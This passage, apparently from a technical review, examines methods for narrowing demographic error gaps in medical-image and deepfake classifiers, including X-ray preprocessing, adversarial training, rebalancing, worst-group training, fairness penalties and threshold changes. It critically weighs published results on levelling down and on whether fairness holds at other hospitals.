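Developers can also try to remove the cue from images before classification. Sutariya and Petersen compared three ways of doing this for chest X-rays. Lung masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains the lungs. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) evens out contrast in small tiles, with a cap to avoid amplifying noise. They trained on MIMIC-CXR, repeated each experiment with five random starts, and used CheXpert as test data from an outside hospital. They also used a probe to measure how well race could be predicted from the network's features.

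| Preparation of the images | AUROC for race (probe) | AUROC for diagnosis | Racial gap in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking hid race best, but it did not change the gap and made diagnosis worse for everyone. It removes diagnostic signs outside the lungs, and the artificial edges of the mask may mislead the network. CLAHE did not make race harder to detect, but it narrowed the gap slightly. As in Wang and colleagues' study, hiding the attribute better did not lead to a narrower gap.

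Cropping looks like the best compromise, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it, but the evidence that it narrows the gap is weak. On the MIMIC-CXR test images, cropping had the widest gap of the four (0.035, compared with 0.033 without any preparation). That test set has only 35 positive images per finding in each racial group, so the AUROC for one finding in one group has a standard error of about 0.05. The CheXpert comparison is larger, but the paper gives no margin of error for the gaps. The untreated classifier was already trained on rotated and flipped images, without side views, so the same steps might do more for a cruder classifier. All the gaps are in AUROC, so the gaps in FNR and FPR are unknown.

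### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most demanding form of invariance training. It searches for the worst small alteration of each picture, rather than using a fixed list of alterations, and trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly. The search usually limits how far any pixel may change. Because this covers many more kinds of change than brightness and hue, one might expect it to remove more bias.

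Training a classifier to ignore non-semantic changes has a side effect that differs between categories. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten categories. The table shows the networks' errors on unattacked test images.

| Category | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
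| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 points |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 points |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 points |

The difference between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The ratio fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, so an auditor who used ratios would not have noticed a problem. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also found that adversarial training tends to widen the gaps that ordinary training leaves between categories.

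Xu and colleagues explained the effect with two bell curves of different widths. Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, ill people's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and there are equal numbers of each. The threshold with the fewest errors is 1.66, which misses 12.1% of ill people and raises false alarms for 4.8% of healthy ones. Now suppose an attacker can move any score by 1 in the wrong direction. Training then has to separate curves centred on 1 and 3, and the best threshold for those is 2.24. On ordinary images, this threshold misses 18.9% of ill people and raises false alarms for only 1.3% of healthy ones. Moving the averages closer together shifts the best threshold towards the more spread-out class, so the classifier makes more errors on that class.

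Xu and colleagues studied categories such as cats and cars, not groups of people. The same mechanism could widen a gap between people if one group's signs of disease are fainter or more varied, but they did not test this. Later researchers have proposed many remedies, including heavier weights for the difficult categories and a different attack strength for each one. *GF-Score* (2026) lists such proposals from 2021 to 2026, nearly all of them about categories. Training to reduce bias can also affect robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites work in which training that improved results for under-represented groups left their examples closer to the decision boundary, where small alterations change the answer more easily.

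Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared groups of people, but used census records instead of images. They combined adversarial training with a limit on how much the share of positive answers could differ between men and women. This roughly halved the difference compared with adversarial training alone. But they warn that a single fairness measure can't replace an audit of every group's error rates.

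Adversarial training may not reduce a network's reliance on non-semantic cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed in a simple linear model that it can increase reliance on spurious features. When the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount, this happens if the spurious feature is larger in scale than the real one. Suppose the edge of a small effusion differs from the surrounding lung by 5 shades of grey, and images from two scanners differ in brightness by 50. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 shades can erase the edge of the effusion but not the difference in brightness. If brightness predicts the label in the training data, adversarial training will favour brightness over the effusion.

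The changes that scanners and phones make to pictures, such as darkening and compression, are usually much larger than those an attacker is allowed to make, but they aren't selected to be the worst possible. *FairSAM* (2025), which proposes a method for classifying damaged pictures more fairly, notes that most research on robustness and fairness has concentrated on attacks and that few methods address fairness under ordinary image damage.

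## Do balanced data and group-aware training reduce the gap?

In group-aware training, the developer labels or estimates the group of the person in each training image, then uses that information to even out errors between groups. Invariance training targets the cue instead and doesn't require group labels. Group-aware methods often narrow error gaps on data like the training data, and a few close most of them. The gains are less reliable at a new hospital or on a new kind of fake image, and some methods close the gap by making the classifier worse for every group.

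| Method | What the developer does | Route to unequal errors that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Trains on equal numbers from each group, or from each combination of group and label | A cue that reveals the group, or that predicts the label in one group only |
| Worst-group training | Gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss | A cue that predicts the label in one group only |
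| Last-layer retraining | Keeps the network's features and refits the final layer on balanced data | A cue that predicts the label in one group only |
| Adversarial removal | Trains the network so that a second network can't tell the group from its features | A cue that reveals the group |
| Fairness penalty | Adds the gap to the training loss | Shifted scores |
| New thresholds | Changes the cut-off after training | Shifted scores |

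None of these methods restores detail that a scanner failed to record.

### Rebalancing the data

In the earlier example of the smoothing filter, group A supplied 90% of the training pictures, and the filter matched the diagnosis in 90% of A's pictures but only half of B's. If the developer trains on equal numbers from A and B, the filter matches the diagnosis in 70% of the training pictures rather than 86%. The most accurate rule then adds ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42 to the score of a smoothed picture, down from 0.91. Worst-group training, which minimises the errors of the worst-performing group, removes the filter's effect completely, because any reliance on the filter raises B's errors in this model.

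| Training | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 24.6% | 17.4 points |
| Equal numbers from A and B | 9.8% | 18.0% | 8.2 points |
| Worst-group | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |

Rebalancing halves the gap. Closing the rest of the gap lowers B's error rate by only 2 more points and raises A's by 6. A real network might do better, because it could find new signs of disease once the filter stopped being useful.

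Developers can balance a dataset only on attributes they have labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to name the objects and actions in photographs, using the COCO dataset for objects and imSitu for actions. They then trained an "attacker", a program that predicts whether a picture shows a man or a woman, from either the picture's true labels alone or the network's outputs alone. Random mistakes make a network's outputs reveal less about gender, so they also corrupted the true labels at random until these were as inaccurate as the network. They defined bias amplification as how much better the attacker predicted gender from the network's outputs than from the corrupted labels.

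The researchers then discarded pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures of men / women | 16,225 / 6,601 | 3,078 / 3,078 | 14,199 / 10,102 | 7,342 / 7,342 |
| Gender guessed correctly from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
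| Gender guessed correctly from the network's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |
| F1 score of the network | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed nearly all the gender information from the labels but left bias amplification unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on unlabelled features of the images. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a network can treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear more often with women, so the network will label too many women as cooking, even if the training set has equal numbers of men and women cooking. A non-semantic cue such as lighting could cause bias in the same way.

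The size of the amplification is less certain than its persistence, because the attacker saw the network's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and scores carry more information. Balancing also discarded 73% of the COCO images, which probably explains most of the fall in F1. The study measured how strongly predictions are associated with gender, not whether the networks made more errors on men or women.

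### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the highest loss in any group instead of the average loss. They defined a group as a combination of label and cue, such as ill people with unsmoothed pictures. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss for each group.
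2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

The table works through one round with invented losses and a step size of 1, much larger than a developer would use.

| Group | Share of pictures | Loss | Weight before | Weight × exp(loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
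| Ill, smoothed | 45% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.154 |
| Healthy, unsmoothed | 45% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.154 |
| Ill, unsmoothed | 5% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.380 |
| Healthy, smoothed | 5% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.311 |

Ordinary training would give the ill people with unsmoothed pictures 5% of the weight in the total loss. After this round they have 38%, and their weight keeps growing until another group has a higher loss.

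Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks. In Waterbirds, they pasted waterbirds mostly onto water backgrounds and land birds mostly onto land backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men.

| Training | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
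|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Worst-group training alone did not improve the worst group's results on CelebA. A large network trained to the end classifies almost every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, so every group's loss is close to zero and reweighting the groups has almost no effect. Stopping early or penalising large network parameters leaves some training errors, and the group weights then determine which groups they fall in. With ordinary training, the same restrictions made the worst group's results worse.

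Training loss also underestimates how badly a classifier does on new pictures from small groups. In Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.1 for a group with 100 pictures and 0.01 for one with 10,000.

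These are the largest gains for a worst-served group in any of the experiments on group-aware training. They come from tasks where the researchers knew the cue and had labelled it in every training picture. A developer who doesn't know that a scanner's filter affects the classifier can't define groups by it.

### Refitting only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) proposed a remedy that takes less computation. The developer trains a network normally, freezes its features, and refits only the final layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the label are unrelated. If one feature responds to the smoothing filter and another to fluid in the lung, the new final layer can ignore the first and rely on the second.

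Replacing the final layer can help only if the network has already learned the signs of disease. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where the filter matched the diagnosis perfectly, the networks learned almost nothing usable about heart failure, so a new final layer would probably have achieved little.

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, took a chest X-ray network already trained on CheXpert and replaced its final layer with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, to predict four findings. They compared this with retraining a whole network using weighted sampling, an adversary, extra altered images of poorly served groups, or active learning, which repeatedly adds the images the network is least sure about. Replacing the final layer did about as well as these methods or better, while fitting roughly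 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. The best combination was XGBoost with active learning, starting with 15,000 images and adding 2,000 in each of ten rounds. It also narrowed the gaps on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital.

Most of the results are gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve, and precision depends on how common a finding is. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients' images showed an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of White patients' images, so part of the original racial gap may reflect this difference in prevalence. The researchers give error rates for one example, effusion in women.

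| | FNR, White women | FNR, Asian women | FNR, Black women | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The gap more than halved, but it was small to begin with, and results for Asian women were slightly worse afterwards. Mottez and colleagues chose thresholds to catch more than 95% of effusions, but these rates mean the classifier caught only about 85%.

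### Hiding the group with an adversary

In adversarial removal, a second network, the critic, is trained to predict the group from the classifier's features. The classifier's total loss is its ordinary loss minus λ times the critic's loss, so it falls when the critic does worse. Suppose λ is 0.5. If the features reveal the group, the ordinary loss might be 0.40 and the critic's loss 0.30, which makes the total 0.25. If the features change so that the critic can only guess between two equally sized groups, the critic's loss rises to 0.69. Even if the ordinary loss rises to 0.45, the total falls to about 0.10, so training favours the change.

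When Wang and colleagues used this method on their photographs, it cut bias amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Covering each person in COCO with a black rectangle cut amplification to 5.3 points but lowered F1 by 12 points, because it also hid the objects around them.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) built an imSitu classifier that first scores each picture for up to 1,976 concepts, such as "kettle" or "piano", and then predicts one of 200 actions from those scores alone. A language model suggested the concepts and CLIP supplied the scores. The researchers expected the concepts to screen out details about the person, but bias amplification was 8.2 points, only slightly below the 8.7 points for a network that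 used CLIP's features directly. Many weak concept scores together still carried gender information.

Keeping only each picture's highest concept scores lowered amplification to 7.8 points without group labels, and adding an adversary lowered it to 6.3. Accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 44.1% for the direct network. Deleting the concepts most closely linked to gender and retraining did not help, because the classifier recovered the same information from other concepts. Jung and colleagues saw a similar substitution when their classifier for blond hair seemed to switch from the face to hair length. Tong and colleagues did not report error rates for men and women.

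### Adding the gap to the loss

The most direct method is a fairness penalty, which adds an estimate of the gap between groups to the training loss. Counts of false positives don't change smoothly as the network's weights change, so developers usually penalise the difference in average scores instead.

Ezeakunne and colleagues, whose detector of AI-generated faces still encoded sex and skin tone, combined this penalty with several other methods. They used the AI-Face benchmark, with six groups defined by sex and skin tone, and called the method intersectional invariant learning (IIL). After one warm-up pass, every training step works as follows:

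1. Draw a batch with the six groups equally represented.
2. Hold the detector fixed and sort the groups into partitions so that the detector's loss differs between partitions as much as possible.
3. Update the detector to reduce its ordinary loss plus three penalties. Two of them are for differences between groups, one in average scores on all faces and one in average scores on real faces. The third is an invariance penalty, which is high if stretching or shrinking all the scores would reduce the loss in any one partition.

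The researchers added the parts one by one in a smaller experiment with 50,000 training images. The equalized-odds gap compares the highest and lowest of the six groups.

| Training | Overall FPR | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 17.2 points |
| Balanced batches | 12.7% | 14.3 points |
| Balanced batches and group penalties | 100% | None, every face called fake |
| All of these and the invariance penalty | 9.2% | 6.5 points |

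Balanced batches alone helped a little. Adding the group penalties then led the detector to label every face fake, which satisfies both penalties perfectly. The same strategy apparently won a fairness competition, but here it emerged from training without being designed in. It also emerged at full scale. The invariance penalty prevented this, but Ezeakunne and colleagues did not report a version with that penalty and without the group penalties, so its own contribution to the smaller gap is unclear.

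At full scale, IIL had an FPR of 2.4% and a gap of 1.5 points on 329,309 test images. An ordinary Xception network, which has the same architecture, had an FPR of 13.0% and a gap of 10.5 points, and PG-FDD, the best earlier fairness method, had 11.0% and 9.6 points. IIL's FPR was no higher than 3.4% for any group, and it still caught at least 97% of fakes in every group, so the improvement didn't come at any group's expense.

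IIL's result is less secure than it looks, for three reasons. The skin-tone labels partly reflect exposure, so IIL evened out errors across apparent skin tone. The researchers also seem to have chosen the final version of the network by its test results, because their selection score of 6.09 exactly matches the score calculated from the published test gaps. The version they rejected scored 6.35, so the effect of this choice is probably small. The most serious problem is that IIL's gap varied widely between collections of test images. It was 5.6, 7.8 and 14.7 points on three collections and 24.1 on FaceForensics++, although the training data included images from all four. Some of this variation is chance. On one collection, several detectors had gaps of exactly 12.5, 37.5 or 87.5 points, which suggests that one group had as few as eight real or fake images.

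*FairReL* penalises differences between groups inside the network instead of in its scores. It freezes almost all of CLIP and trains only a small added part, on the assumption that bias from skewed training data will collect there. One penalty reduces differences between groups in the strength of each band of spatial frequencies, with more weight on the most uneven bands. The other reduces differences between groups' average features in the added part, separately for real and fake faces. The researchers found that groups differed most in the low frequencies, where skin tone and lighting show, while real and fake faces differed more in the fine detail. This finding is the best evidence that the penalties can reduce a non-semantic difference without erasing the traces of generation.

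They trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on three other collections. The table shows the sum, over the six groups, of how far each group's false positive rate was from the overall rate.

| Training, all with the same network | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 19.6 | 19.4 | 52.0 |
| Penalty on the scores | 18.9 | 18.6 | 50.8 |
| Adversary | 18.2 | 18.1 | 49.7 |
| Matching group averages in all features | 18.0 | 17.8 | 49.2 |
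| *FairReL* | 10.1 | 13.6 | 38.4 |

The standard methods barely helped on new collections, but *FairReL* did clearly better. Its AUROC also rose slightly, to 0.81, 0.86 and 0.66. On DFDC, however, an AUROC of 0.66 makes it a poor detector for any group, and the differences in FPR were still large.

A related method had more mixed results. Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, removed the feature channels that best distinguished groups, then penalised differences between each group's scores and the scores of all groups combined. On FaceForensics++, AUROC rose from 0.927 to 0.977, and the same summed FPR difference fell from 36.0 to 20.2 across groups that combine sex and race. PG-FDD had almost the same AUROC but a smaller FPR difference, at 9.2.

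### Changing thresholds after training

A hospital or website often can't retrain a classifier that it bought. It can still change the threshold or correct the scores. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* tests three such methods that leave the detector untouched:

- A threshold for each group, chosen to raise the accuracy of the worst-served group.
- A threshold for each cluster of similar-looking faces, which needs no group labels.
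- Face-Feature Tuning (FFT), a small network that takes the detector's score and a face embedding (a list of 512 numbers from a face-recognition network) and produces a corrected score. It learns from real and fake labels only.

DAG-FDD and PG-FDD are detectors trained from the start to be fairer. They were tested on OpenForensics, a collection of real and manipulated faces, with 14 groups based on sex and ethnicity.

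| Xception detector | Accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | FPR gap | TPR gap | Groups no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.9% | 92.9% | 5.3 points | 15.4 points | |
| Threshold per group | 92.7% | 87.0% | 18.7 | 42.1 | 2 of 14 |
| Threshold per cluster | 94.1% | 92.6% | 6.3 | 13.0 | 0 of 14 |
| FFT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 6.3 | 14.0 | 13 of 14 |
| DAG-FDD | 97.1% | 95.2% | 2.1 | 13.1 | 14 of 14 |
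| PG-FDD | 96.4% | 94.5% | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14 of 14 |

Separate thresholds for each group did worst, even on the worst group's accuracy, which they were supposed to raise. This is probably because the developer has to fit 14 thresholds on a limited validation set, and the ones for small groups fit its noise. FFT improved accuracy for nearly everyone but hardly changed the gaps. Retraining gave better results here. With a smaller network, FFT came close to the retrained detectors, reaching 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for DAG-FDD.

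None of the methods worked well on an unfamiliar kind of fake. On a manipulation method left out of training, FFT raised Xception's accuracy from 41.4% to 63.9%. But Xception's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, so most of the gain came from a better cut-off. The gap in TPR also widened from 24 to 55 points.

### Levelling down

A smaller gap can mean that a badly served group is doing better, or that every group is doing worse. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer starts with an ordinary classifier and compares two fairer ones.

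| Classifier | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Fairer, helps B | 91% | 88% | 3 points |
| Fairer, helps nobody | 85% | 82% | 3 points |

A classifier can narrow the gap between groups while becoming less accurate even for the group it serves worst. An auditor who reports only the gap and a modest fall in overall accuracy may mistake this for a reasonable tradeoff. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that this often happens with image classifiers. When they strengthened a fairness penalty on CelebA, the gap in true positive rate between men and women shrank, but accuracy for the worst-served group also fell.

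Their explanation, like Sagawa and colleagues' result, starts from the fact that a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly. Both groups therefore have almost no errors on those pictures, and the gap between them is already close to zero. The gap on new pictures appears because the network's accuracy drops by different amounts for the two groups, and a penalty calculated on training pictures does not measure this difference. The penalty can still shrink the gap by disrupting training, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates for everyone.

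*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives a more general reason. Most fairness measures require groups to be equal but don't specify how well they should be served. Training that maximises accuracy subject to equality will therefore often make the classifier perform worse for the better-served group.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group and using held-out images to decide which group needs help. Generating extra training images for that group was the only method they compared that improved results for the disadvantaged groups.

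Other results show that levelling down isn't inevitable. On the same celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst group's accuracy from 41% to 88% by stopping the network from fitting its training pictures perfectly, the remedy that Zietlow's explanation suggests. The two studies also count groups differently. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training pictures, and average accuracy fell by 3 points when the network learned to recognise them. To an auditor who measures accuracy for all men and all women, the same training could look like levelling down, although the network mislabels far fewer blond men. On OpenForensics, the fairness-trained detectors in the table above were at least as accurate as the ordinary one for all 14 groups.

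### Does a fair classifier stay fair at another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested many of these methods together in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a preprint of the study with probes on X-ray, skin and eye images. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, effusion, enlarged heart and collapsed lung), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods were ordinary training, equal sampling of groups, worst-group training, an adversary, an adversary that compares only patients with the same diagnosis, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. They then tested the networks on five other collections (CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest from Spain, VinDr and SIIM). They also trained classifiers on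 32,259 skin images and 6,800 eye images.

They measured the FPR gap for "no finding" and the FNR gap for the other labels, since both rates reflect how often the classifier misses ill people. They compared patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40, and White patients with Black patients. Gaps between the age groups reached 30 points.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between a probe's AUROC for the attribute and the gap was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks using demographic information as a shortcut are less fair.

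That claim is stronger than the results support. The published p-values imply that each correlation rests on only about 25 to 35 networks. If the networks trained with an adversary had weak encoding and small gaps, and the rest had neither, the correlation would mainly compare two kinds of training, and the adversary could have narrowed the gap by some means other than weakening the encoding. Brown and colleagues varied only the encoding of age in their shortcut test and found a weaker link for effusion in unaltered data. Kim and colleagues removed race from the features entirely and barely changed the AUROC gap, although their test could miss shifted scores.

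The training methods worked well on MIMIC-CXR itself. An ordinary classifier for enlarged hearts had an FNR gap of 20 points between the age groups, and some of the networks trained with worst-group weighting or an adversary closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. The methods also worked for other combinations of finding and attribute, and when the researchers measured the AUROC of the worst-served group. In the eye images, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups was 43 points, and the methods again narrowed it with little loss of performance. The skin classifiers had gaps below 2 points even without these methods.

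For "no finding", classifiers with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85. A score is well calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% have the condition. The conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is partly unavoidable when a condition is more common in one group. In the earlier example of a scanner that revealed the group, equalising the error rates meant treating people in B as if half of them were ill, when only 20% were, so their scores would overstate the risk. The fairer classifiers for "no finding" also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

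Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC on data from other hospitals, but a smaller fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR often didn't predict a smaller gap elsewhere. The correlation between the gaps on MIMIC-CXR and those on the other collections ranged from 0.98 (effusion, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race). It was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of label and attribute and below 0.5 in 3 more.

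Training that evens out errors at one hospital controls only the gap at that hospital. The gap at a new hospital equals the old gap plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the FPRs of men and women differed by only 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, the FPR rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points.

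The calculation doesn't explain why women's errors rose more. The new hospital may take more of its images of women in an unfamiliar view or at a different exposure, but the researchers did not examine this. They also chose a new threshold for each collection to maximize the F1 score. That threshold depends on how common the disease is, so changing it may have affected the two groups' error rates by different amounts.

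Yang and colleagues compared ways for a developer with data from only one hospital to choose among trained networks. Over 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, the networks that encoded the attribute least had smaller gaps on the outside data than the networks with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, training with an adversary did best. A plausible reason is that a network can close the gap at one hospital through biases that offset each other there but not when conditions change. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is far too small for 42 combinations and probably reflects the number of times the researchers resampled them, so the advantage is real in these data but less certain than the p-value implies.

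### What group labels cost

Most of these methods need group labels only during training, so a hospital could run the classifier without recording anyone's race. Using a separate threshold for each group, however, requires the group label for every new patient or photograph.

Group labels are often missing. Yang and colleagues couldn't measure racial gaps on four of their six chest X-ray collections because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. Developers of face detectors usually estimate missing labels with software, as in AI-Face and OpenForensics. In some settings, collecting the labels is legally or ethically difficult.

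DAG-FDD avoids group labels by minimising the average loss on the worst-classified share of the training pictures. If that share is 10%, its average loss is an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least 10% of the pictures. A group that makes up 2% has no such protection. DAW-FDD uses group labels, and comparisons of the two methods are inconsistent. They performed almost equally well on OpenForensics. On AI-Face, the equalized-odds gap across six groups was 12.2 points without labels and 16.6 with them, and an ordinary Xception had a smaller gap than either, at 10.5. Ding and colleagues found the reverse order on FaceForensics++, where summed FPR differences were 36.0 for the ordinary network, 24.1 without labels and 14.4 with them.

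FFT needs no group labels either, but it computes a face embedding for everyone it checks. Face-recognition systems use such embeddings to identify people, so a website that adopts FFT to avoid recording ethnicity would handle data that could identify them.
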